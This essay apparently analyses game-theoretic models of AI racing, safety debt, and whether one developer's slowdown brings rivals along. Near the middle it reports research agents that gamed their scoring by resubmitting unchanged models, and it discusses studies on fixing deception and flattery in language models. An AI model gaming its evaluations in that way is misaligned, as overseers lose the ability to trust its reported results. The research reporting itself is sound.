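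Stafford and colleagues find that the most dangerous competitor is sometimes a capable laggard. A country far behind has little to gain by gambling, so it waits. A country level with its rival can also be somewhat cautious, because it may still win later with a safer version. A country has more reason to gamble when it is behind, hates the thought of losing, and has technology just good enough to give it a chance. So when the laggard catches up, the shared risk falls if enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but rises if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak.

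This complicates the advice one might take from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model a bigger lead always lets the leader be at least as safe. A leader that slows down gives its rival time to catch up. A rival that was already gambling might then take fewer risks, but one that had been waiting might start to gamble. The leader would need to know which kind of rival it has, and Stafford and colleagues warn against helping or hindering a competitor based on their results. They are more confident about enmity, which never lowers the risk in their model and often raises it.

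*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows that making a technology somewhat safer can tempt countries to deploy it when they would otherwise have held back. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, if deploying the most powerful available version carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent, the countries can settle into an equilibrium in which neither uses that version until one of them has fully mastered the technology. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always use it. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Past a certain point, further improvements lower the total risk. For a developer, this means that half-finished safety work may not make anyone safer if it is just reassuring enough to justify an early release.

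### Which harms follow which pattern

Stafford and colleagues sort the unintended harms of military AI into malfunctions, proliferation and changes that make countries quicker to start or escalate a conflict. But we can't work out how two developers' risks combine just from knowing what might go wrong, so we have to use some judgement.

Accidents in testing are the clearest case of harm that adds up. Each developer runs its own tests, and a rival's recklessness doesn't make those tests any safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a Soviet biological weapons laboratory that caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. A careless laboratory in another country would have added a second chance of an outbreak, whatever the Soviet scientists were doing. A developer that tests carefully therefore removes its own share of the danger.

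Theft of model weights is a partly similar case. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If two companies each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their weights, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 19 per cent. Better security at one company lowers that chance. But a thief who already has one powerful model gains less from stealing another, so the second theft may do less harm than the first, unless the thieves are different people or the second model is better.

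One developer's safeguards probably prevent some misuse, but fewer cases than the number of requests it refuses. Someone determined to get help with a cyberattack can try one model after another until one provides it, so a careful developer's refusal may only send that person to a careless competitor. A less determined person might give up after the first refusal, or might not know which other model to try.

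Loss of control is the hardest risk to classify. If one system pulls so far ahead that it determines what happens to all later systems, only its developer's care matters. If several companies have comparable systems within weeks of one another, each careless company probably adds its own chance of disaster, so one company's restraint lowers the total risk. People who disagree about whether a careful developer does any good by falling behind may be disagreeing about how suddenly AI will become powerful.

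### The suicide region

The "suicide region", in which players race even though they expect a loss, follows from two payoffs that Tan set out in a paper first posted in December 2025. Let V be the value of AGI to whoever deploys it, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost to each player if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. If the player in second place gets nothing from a successful AGI, the payoffs are:

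- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels, so deploying first is better whenever πV > I.

For example, suppose V = 100, π = 50 per cent, D = 200 and I = 10. The leader can expect −60 and the follower −100. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −160 and −200, but the leader is still 40 better off than the follower. Deployment would be worthwhile in its own right only if V were above 220 when D is 200, or above 420 when D is 400, but in both cases players prefer to go first whenever V is above 20. The suicide region is therefore the range of V from 20 to 220 in the first case and from 20 to 420 in the second.

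Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country can avoid a nuclear war by not striking first, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In the AI race Tan describes, a player that waits is no safer than one that deploys. Tan concludes that even a smaller AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs.

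The algebra is correct, but the cancellation requires the probability of safety to be the same whoever deploys, which is an odd assumption in a model where safety improves as players spend more time on research. If the rival would deploy later, its system should be safer. Suppose the delay raises the probability of safety from 50 to 75 per cent. The follower's payoff becomes −50, which is better than the leader's −60, so the developer should wait. Waiting is worthwhile here whenever the rival's system is more than 70 per cent likely to be safe. A worse catastrophe strengthens the case for restraint, since raising D to 400 lowers this threshold to 60 per cent.

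The same comparison favours haste if the developer thinks its rival is more careless. If the rival's system has only a 30 per cent chance of being safe, and D is 200 again, the follower's payoff falls to −140 and the gain from deploying first doubles from 40 to 80. Tan calls the additional 40 a "saviour premium" and finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. Each may sincerely believe his own company is the safest, but they can't all be right. A developer that relies on this reasoning owes outsiders some evidence that its safety work is better than its rivals'.

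Tan's other assumption is that second place is worth almost nothing. This is easier to believe of countries, which are the players in the model, than of companies competing with comparable products. In the example, if the follower kept 40 per cent of the value, leader and follower would both get −80, and going first would bring no advantage. The game also ends at the first deployment, so a second careless deployment can't add further danger. Tan's result therefore can't show that restraint is useless when the harms from separate deployments add up.

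In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about countries developing superintelligence. A country in their model can race, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its work as safe as possible. The country that is ahead may pause and still have a good chance of winning. If a country thinks losing control would be bad enough, pausing is its best choice even when its rival keeps racing. Pausing may become the best choice for the leading country before it does for the other, in which case the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

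The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Its authors also concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Still, they show that a player can leave a shared catastrophe out of the decision only if the player's own choice makes no difference to the risk.

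### Harm to the company and harm to everyone

The tables so far count only the harm to the developers. Suppose each careless release does 200 in total harm, including 12 to each of the two developers, and that the harms from separate releases add up. A developer facing a careless rival gets 36 if it is careless too (60 minus 24) and 28 if it is careful (40 minus 12). If it counts only its own payoff, it does better by 8 when it is careless.

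The result is very different for society as a whole. The developer that holds back gives up 20 in expected position, but its rival gains the same 20. The restraint also prevents harm worth 200, including 188 that would have fallen on others. The example leaves out what customers gain from having a system sooner. Those gains could be large, but they would have to come to nearly 200 before the early release was worth it for society.

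Even Tan's estimate of what would be best for society understates this problem, because it omits losses to people outside the race. Tan imagines a planner who counts the catastrophe twice, once for each player, and so deploys later than either player would. If people outside the race stand to lose more than the players do, the planner should wait even longer.

A company's share of the harm can also change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that a disaster could hit all developers equally without destroying civilisation, for instance by leading to a complete ban on the technology. A company that expected such a ban would have more to lose from an accident, whether its own or its rival's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms choosing how fast to advance, supports the general point that firms find it easier to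 keep to a safe pace when they take losses to society into account.

A developer that bears 12 out of 200 may be right that it would lose more by waiting than it would gain. But that claim covers only the developer's own losses and gains, so it gives the public no reason to believe that waiting would make nobody safer.

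## How safety debt grows and when paying it down stops being worthwhile

The argument for releasing early ends with a promise to do the safety work later. To test that promise, we need a model in which safety debt builds up while developers hurry, and they can stop at any time to do the postponed work.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh build such a model. Two firms each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's progress adds up to its capability. Safety, which could stand for the state of alignment research or for how well prepared institutions are, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. If A is the capability of the leading firm and X is the level of safety, then

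D = A − X

is the distance by which capability has outrun safety.

A disaster can happen only when D is above zero. It can then happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

D fits the definition of safety debt well, though reading it that way is an interpretation of the model and not part of it. A racing leader adds to the debt at a rate of 1 − g, and a pause reduces it at a rate of g. Each month of racing therefore takes (1 − g)/g months of pausing to make up, which is one month if g is 0.5 and four months if g is 0.2.

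Before a disaster, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α > β > 0.

With α = 2 and β = 1, one unit of progress multiplies a firm's own profit by about 7.4 and cuts its rival's to about 37 per cent of what it was. If both firms advance by one unit, each firm's profit is multiplied by about 2.7. Firms therefore gain from having better technology as well as from being ahead, whereas RAND's four quantities depended only on who came first. Firms also value profits less the later they come, at a discount rate r.

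### Three regimes

This example uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. These values don't describe any real company. To keep the arithmetic simple, the disaster rate is the same for any D above zero. Two firms start level with each other and exactly on the safety line.

If both firms pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 with no risk of disaster. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but a disaster may end them. Racing adds 0.5 to the growth rate, so both firms prefer it if the disaster rate is below 0.5.

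Now suppose that one firm is ahead and its rival never stops racing. If the leader slows from 1 to 0.5, its profit growth falls by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, but it escapes the danger until its rival catches up. Slowing down therefore benefits the leader, at least for a while, if the disaster rate is above 1.0. A firm that is level with a racing rival has no such reason to slow down, because the rival's capability then determines the danger.

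These two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, divide the possibilities into three regimes.

| Disaster rate | What can be an equilibrium | Closest simple game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Deadlock |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing | Stag hunt |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only | Being careful is best |

In the equilibria here, each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and of safety. In the top row, "racing only" means that the firms can't sustain joint pacing from the safety line.

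There is no prisoner's dilemma in this table. Joint pacing fails only when both firms would rather race, because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up and can respond, so speeding up gives neither a lasting lead. Firms that can hide their progress are in a worse position, which affects whether one developer's slowdown can get its rivals to slow down too.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so firms can keep to a safe pace at a lower level of danger. If g were 0.9, the cutoffs would be 0.1 and 0.2. Greater patience also helps when danger rises with D, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

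### When a pause no longer pays

We measure a firm's prospects in multiples of what it currently earns per unit of time. At a disaster rate of 0.8, which is in the middle regime, pacing forever from the safety line is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40, while racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.8) = 0.357. Both firms prefer pacing, and pacing is an equilibrium.

But suppose that they have already raced for a while and are level with each other at some distance D above the safety line. They can pause together until safety catches up and then pace, or they can race on. The value of pausing works out as follows:

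1. The wait lasts T = D/0.5.
2. Profits don't grow during the wait. Discounting and the risk of disaster shrink their expected value at a combined rate of 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, so the profits earned while waiting are worth (1 − e^(−3.8T))/3.8.
3. If the firms survive the wait, they can pace from then on, which is worth 0.40. Discounting and the risk of disaster reduce this to 0.40 × e^(−3.8T).
4. Adding the two gives 0.263 + 0.137 × e^(−3.8T).

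Racing on is still worth 0.357 however large D is, because the disaster rate doesn't depend on D here. Pausing is worth the same when e^(−3.8T) is about 0.687, which makes T about 0.099 and D about 0.049. The firms do better to pause if their debt is below that level, but otherwise they do better to race on, and they never stop.

The limit depends on how dangerous the debt is:

| Disaster rate | Value of pacing from the safety line | Value of racing | Most debt worth paying off |
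|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.385 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.357 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.073 |
| 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.154 | 0.171 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.045 | 0.113 |

As the danger rises, firms are at first willing to pay off more debt, but beyond a rate of about 4.5 the limit on how much they will pay off falls again. Waiting is then so dangerous that the firms probably won't survive to benefit from the added safety, so they may as well take their profits now.

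The length of these units in calendar time depends on how heavily a firm discounts future profits. A discount rate of 3 would make one unit thirty years for a firm that discounts them at 10 per cent a year, and ten years for a firm that discounts them at 30 per cent. So 0.049 is not a number of weeks or months that a company could safely fall behind. The limit also depends heavily on the assumption that the danger arrives all at once. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the disaster rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to D. The same comparison then gives a limit of about 0.65, roughly ten times the limit for a constant rate that makes racing from the safety line equally unattractive.

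Regardless of these details, whenever pacing beats racing from the safety line, there is a limit to how much safety debt firms can build up before catching up stops being worthwhile. Two firms that sincerely intend to do the work later may therefore defer it until catching up is no longer in their interest. Racing on then adds to the debt, which makes a pause even less attractive.

The calculation above assumes that both firms would pause together and keep their word, and past the limit they still prefer to race, so trust between them doesn't solve this problem. In the terms of one-shot games, the debt has turned a stag hunt into a deadlock. Developers who want an agreement to slow down have a reason to make it before the debt is large, because the same agreement may appeal to neither firm later.

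Whether firms race or pace matters much less to them than to everyone else. At a disaster rate of 0.8, racing from the safety line lowers each firm's value by about 11 per cent. But in this model, racing forever is certain to lead to a disaster eventually, while pacing never does.

Some borrowing is worthwhile, however. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.9) and the danger rises with D. A leader already slightly above the safety line does best by racing a little further before pausing. This is close to Cunningham's advice to programmers. But a developer needs to know its limit before reaching it, and nobody can currently measure D for a real system.

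### Short races and long ones

The race in that model has no finish line, but many developers think their own race has one. How close they think it is affects whether skipping safety work is worthwhile.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of developers that race against each other in pairs over a number of rounds. A developer can be safe or unsafe in each round. Being safe costs 1, and being unsafe makes it faster, by a factor of 1.5 in the main example. In each round the two developers split a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes the last round first wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that is unsafe throughout also runs a risk, p, of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. (Apart from the chance of being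 caught, which Han and colleagues also include, these are the round-by-round payoffs in the experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.)

In a race of 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round, so it matters much more than the benefit of 4. Whether being unsafe is worthwhile then depends on two comparisons.

Two developers of the same type each expect half the prize, but unsafe ones reach it in two-thirds of the time. Han and colleagues average payoffs over rounds, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much per round to unsafe developers. Two unsafe developers therefore do better than two safe ones if 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which is true when the risk, p, is below 33 per cent.

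If half the developers in a population are safe and half are unsafe, a safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one. With the extra speed included, an unsafe developer does better if 1.5 × 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.5, which means the risk p must be below about 78 per cent.

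| Risk of a setback | What developers end up doing | What would pay them best as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

For any speed s, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). The middle row, which is the dilemma, covers almost half of all possible risks in this example. As the number of teams grows beyond two, the dilemma extends to higher risks until the bottom row disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer that wins.

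In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers depend mainly on their regular income. Safe developers do well over a wide range of risks. So do developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move, because they can punish an unsafe opponent for most of the race. If nobody detects unsafe work, two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1, so being unsafe pays better as long as the risk is below 50 per cent. Han and colleagues find that the population can still settle on being safe at some of these risks, which is the opposite of the usual dilemma. They conclude that regulators should encourage faster development in such cases.

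That advice follows only if "social welfare" means the average payoff of the developers, as it does in their model. They also study disasters that hurt every participant in the race, but they don't count people outside it. A 30 per cent risk might be acceptable if a company would lose only its own money. If the setback also harms the public, safe development becomes better for society at a lower level of risk, which makes the dilemma larger in a short race.

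The contrast between short and long races is more useful than the exact boundaries. A developer that expects steady income from a series of products is like a player in the long race and has less to gain from cutting corners. A developer that believes the next model or two will decide everything is like a player in the short race. Such a developer is the most tempted to promise to do safety work later, but the promise is worth very little because by then the prize will be gone.

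Companies don't compete with randomly chosen rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which a few developers compete with many others, while most compete with only a few. Unsafe development is then considerably less common than under random matching, for almost all levels of risk. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected developers.

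### Is safety work cheaper later?

The best argument for deferring safety work is that the same work may cost less, or achieve more, if developers do it later. This argument has little to do with rivals.

One reason to put off safety work is that researchers can test a system only once it exists. Safety work on a weaker model may fix flaws that its successor doesn't have and miss new ones. Another reason is that computing power keeps growing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a scenario in which a laboratory that devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety has twice as much for safety after six months, at the same percentage. The most important reason is that AI systems may soon do much of the safety work themselves.

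There is now some evidence for this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked its scores on several tests, then repeated this process for up to two days. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable.

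For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for fixing seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 per cent.

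The contest was unfair to the human researchers, who couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair one. Still, for these faults the agents were probably cheap and good enough, and a developer doesn't need them to be better than people.

A smaller experiment comes closer to what a developer would do. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. It raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had all of Anthropic's training. So a weaker model can do useful safety work on a stronger one. But the score covers only the same ten faults, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive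 extensive further training on other tasks.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a similar success on the more open research problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Their agents outperformed human researchers too.

#### What agents can't easily check

All these tasks have scores that an agent can try to raise. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important safety questions have no such scores. A developer ultimately has to judge whether a new system is safe enough to use. That requires inferring from test results how the system would behave in situations nobody can safely try out, and combining many pieces of evidence that may all share the same mistake.

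Human researchers get such judgements wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same errors, so ten agents that agree may provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but researchers working on a dangerous AI system may discover the mistake only after deploying it.

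In the experiment with ten faults, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. It is reassuring that they caught so much of it, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it, and the researchers could check the agents' work against a score.

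The claim that safety work will take less effort later is fairly strong for known faults that a test can measure, but weak for unknown faults and for the final judgement about whether a system is safe. A developer that defers all safety work because agents can do the measurable part will be left with the part that agents can't yet do reliably.

#### Faster safety work, faster everything

Even safety work that takes few resources helps only if it speeds up relative to capability. In the running example with a disaster rate of 0.8, raising the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the largest debt worth repaying from 0.049 to 0.194. This is the strongest case for deferral, since a debt of 0.1, which the firms would never have repaid before, becomes worth repaying.

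But the same AI systems also speed up capability research. Suppose they double the speed of both, so that a racing firm advances at 2 and safety at 1. Racing then adds 1.0 to profit growth instead of 0.5. That is more than the disaster rate of 0.8, so the firms prefer racing even from the safety line, and no amount of debt is worth clearing. Chen and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. If safety's speed fell to 0.3 while racing stayed at 1, the limit would shrink to about 0.01.

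In Gan's model, early safety research has a lasting benefit because it builds up knowledge that protects every later system. With his illustrative numbers, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. Slowing down also causes only a modest delay, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. A laboratory that halves the share of computing power it devotes to capability research takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to make the same progress.

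Most reasons for doing safety work later justify starting it later, but not releasing a system before that work is done. If researchers need a fully trained system to test, they can test it between training and release. If agents can fix known faults in 60 hours, a developer can reasonably wait 60 hours. The less effort safety work takes, the harder it is to justify releasing a system without it.

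### What the model leaves out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't change how fast the safety line moves. Real developers can move researchers and computing power into safety work, which would let them reduce their safety debt faster and make larger debts worth clearing. They can also move these resources out again when a release is close, so the debt may grow faster than the model implies just when competition is fiercest. Extra resources also have diminishing returns. In Gan's model, raising every laboratory's safety share to 25 per cent, five times the usual level, lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Most of the danger remains because the laboratories are still racing.

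A real developer can also withdraw a system or restrict who may use it, whereas a firm in the model can only pause while safety catches up. Withdrawal would end some of the danger immediately, at the cost of current profits, but would do little about stolen model weights or instructions that have already spread. Withdrawal also becomes more expensive as customers build their own products on the system. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* describes debts that stay hidden while they spread from one part of a system to the parts that depend on it. Such debt takes longer to pay off as it ages, whereas firms in the model repay debt at a constant speed.

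The model also has only two firms. With more firms, all would have to hold back to keep the frontier at the safety line, since any one that raced ahead would endanger the rest. The two-firm results may therefore be too optimistic about pacing in an industry with five or six serious competitors, although they don't settle the matter.

The model's most important omission is the harm a disaster does to outsiders. It includes only the firms' lost future profits. In the example with a disaster rate of 0.8, the most debt worth paying off would rise from 0.049 to about 0.11 if each firm also counted a loss to outsiders equal to its own value on the safety line, and to about 0.31 if that loss were ten times as large. A pause can therefore stop being worthwhile for a company at a level of debt where the public would still gain a great deal from it.

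## Can one developer's slowdown bring its rivals along?

A developer may affect what its rival does next even if it can't change what the rival does today. As Nash pointed out about Flood and Dresher's experiment, players who meet repeatedly can punish one round's defection in a later round.

Game theorists have known for more than fifty years that repeated play can make cooperation possible. Their main result, the folk theorem, is that players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain outcomes that they couldn't sustain in a single round, including mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. One simple strategy that can sustain cooperation is the grim trigger, in which a developer is careful until its rival accelerates and then accelerates in every later round. A rival that is tempted to accelerate then has to weigh one good round against all the later ones. But the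 theorem only shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both developers to accelerate in every round, and the theorem doesn't show how they could move from that equilibrium to cooperation.

The players also must not know which round is last. In a known last round, neither has any later punishment to fear, so both accelerate. Since both can foresee this, being careful in the round before gains them nothing, and they accelerate then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

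### A race that ends when AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once, a critical feature that the standard repeated game misses. In their repeated game, two players choose between care and acceleration in every round. With probability p, AGI doesn't arrive, and each player collects an interim return, such as the income from its current products. Otherwise AGI arrives, the players get the payoffs from the one-shot table, and the game ends.

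Take the running example with c = 12, which was a prisoner's dilemma, and add some invented interim returns:

| Interim return per round | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 10 | 2 |
| **Developer accelerates** | 14 | 6 |

Suppose that p is 0.5 and that the rival follows the grim trigger.

- If the developer is always careful, it can expect one round of interim returns before AGI arrives, worth 10, and then 60. Its total is 70.
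- If it accelerates now, there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI arrives immediately, which gives it 68. Otherwise it collects 14 and then faces a rival that accelerates for the rest of the game. That is worth another 54 (48 at the end, plus one expected round at 6), which also makes 68. Its total is therefore 68.

So the developer does slightly better by being careful. If p is 0.4, however, the same calculation gives 66.7 for being careful and 67.2 for accelerating, so cooperation fails. The cutoff is about 0.42. At p = 0.8, being careful gives 100 and accelerating only 82.4.

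Cooperation here depends entirely on the threat. If both developers had to choose once and stick to their choice until AGI arrived, a developer facing a careful rival would do better by accelerating, whatever the value of p. It would get 14 instead of 10 in every interim round and 68 instead of 60 at the end.

It also depends on the assumption that two careful developers earn more in the meantime than two that race. That could be true if racing forces companies to spend heavily on computing power and cut their prices, but faster development also gives them better products to sell. If they earned 10 per round either way, p would have to be above 0.5. If they earned 12 by racing together, no value of p would be high enough.

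The result about p holds more generally, because a developer that thinks AGI is near has little future income to lose and few rounds left in which a rival could punish it. The game then becomes more like the one-shot dilemma. Fear of the technology has the opposite effect, since greater expected harm makes care more worthwhile. At p = 0.4, raising the harm from 12 to 13 makes care worthwhile again, but at p = 0.1 the harm has to be above 18. People who expect AGI soon are often the ones who fear it most, so the two effects may partly cancel. The developer most likely to break an agreement is one that expects AGI within a release or two and thinks the danger is moderate.

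The grim trigger also makes misjudgments permanent. If a developer mistakes a rival's ordinary progress for racing, both will race until the end. Racing to punish a rival also endangers people who had no part in the agreement.

### Rivals can punish only what they can see

A developer can't respond to acceleration that it hasn't noticed. Abraham and colleagues make this point about countries, but companies have the same problem, since they use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them.

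*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that with full visibility, a grim trigger can sustain joint pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, unless the danger is so great that a firm would slow down even if its rival raced. In that case, its threat to race forever wouldn't be credible. The paper then assumes a lag, L, between developing a model internally and deploying it. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after this lag, and models earn profits and create danger only once deployed.

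A firm that breaks the agreement can now race for a period of L before its rival finds out. By then it is ahead by (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety. The rival starts racing too, but both now move at full speed, so the rival never closes the gap. In the debt example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5, with a constant disaster rate), their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

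| Disaster rate | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

At a rate of 0.8 and a lag of 0.35, the cheat's permanent lead raises its profits by about 19 per cent compared with racing without a lead, which is just enough to offset the danger. At a rate of 0.6, the danger deters less, so a gain of less than 5 per cent is enough. Firms therefore need to watch each other most closely when the danger is real but not extreme. Visibility makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

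For a firm that discounts profits at 30 per cent a year, the limits of 0.35 and 0.09 are about three and a half years and ten months. If the firm expects the race to end so soon that it values profits a year from now at only a twentieth of today's, and the other rates in the example speed up to match, the limits shrink to about four months and one month. As in RAND's game, restraint is harder to sustain when the players expect the end to come soon.

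The model probably understates the danger of secrecy, because a real AI system can cause harm before its release, for example if somebody steals it. It is also rather pessimistic, because firms can choose to reveal their progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to doing so, perhaps by letting outside evaluators watch their internal work.

### What a trial slowdown costs

Both games start with firms already cooperating. Fudenberg and Koh also consider how cooperation might begin when a leader slows down on its own. In their example, the leader is exactly on the safety line and 0.1 units ahead of a rival that is racing. The leader slows to the speed of safety, and the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. From then on, they either pace together or race together.

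If the rival keeps racing and the leader goes back to racing too, the slowdown was a mistake. When the danger is equivalent to a constant disaster rate of 0.9, the leader's prospects are then worth 0.340 times its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.345 if it had never slowed down. But if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, they are worth 0.370 times that rate. We can use these values to work out how confident the leader needs to be that its rival will follow, and the same calculation works for other disaster rates.

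| Disaster rate | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows, rival doesn't follow | Leader slows, rival follows | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.361 | 0.370 | Slowing never pays |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.370 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 | 17% |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.370 | Any |

At a rate of 0.9, the leader loses only about 1.5 per cent of its value if a slowdown fails, so a 17 per cent chance of success justifies trying. The rival needs to see the slowdown, and the leader needs to be able to tell whether the rival has followed, but the leader doesn't need proof that its rival is trustworthy.

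The longer the leader's lead, the more it loses by waiting to see whether its rival will slow down too. If it were 0.3 ahead instead of 0.1, it would do slightly better by racing even if it were certain that the rival would follow. So a developer that builds up a large lead so that it can pause may no longer want to pause once it has that lead.

In this model, only the leader can start a slowdown. If the rival slows down before it has caught up, the leader has to wait longer for it, which makes the leader more likely to race on.

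These numbers describe only the leader's profits. People outside the two firms would gain from joint pacing at every disaster rate in the table, so they would want the leader to try even with a much lower chance of success.

### The case against stopping alone

In autumn 2026 a public argument broke out over exactly this choice. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an essay called "Against SURA". The letters stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The best account of it comes from an opponent, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). Alexander describes SURA as the view that stopping alone is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". On this view:

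- companies that take the dangers seriously must stop even if they expect others to carry on.
- their employees should quit, including those who work on safety.
- countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whether or not other countries do.

Alexander most wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. He calls everything else Plan C, and thinks a large share of the futures that turn out well will come from it. He objects to SURA because it uses up Plan C's resources to improve the odds of Plan A. If the careful companies stop and the race continues, only the careless ones will be left.

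Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets out Plan C step by step in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race, and widen their lead as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves, unless there is only one of them.
3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
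4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

This is the argument for putting off safety work, plus an answer to when that work will happen. It assumes that careless rivals won't respond to restraint, that a lead is extremely valuable, and that careful companies will use the time a lead gives them to work on safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives some support to the first of these assumptions. Suppose the disaster rate is 0.8 and one of two level firms stops for good. The other firm gets 0.556 times its current rate of profit if it races on and 0.5 times if it stays on the safety line, so it races. With an active competitor it would have been willing to pace, because racing would have provoked a race. Stopping for good takes away that deterrent, although it also removes the stopped firm's own share of the danger.

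The same models make the other steps of Plan C look weaker. If several careful companies remain, they have to agree on their pause just before the race ends, when the threat of future punishment deters least. If only one remains, it has to see its rivals' internal progress to know how close they are and release at the last moment.

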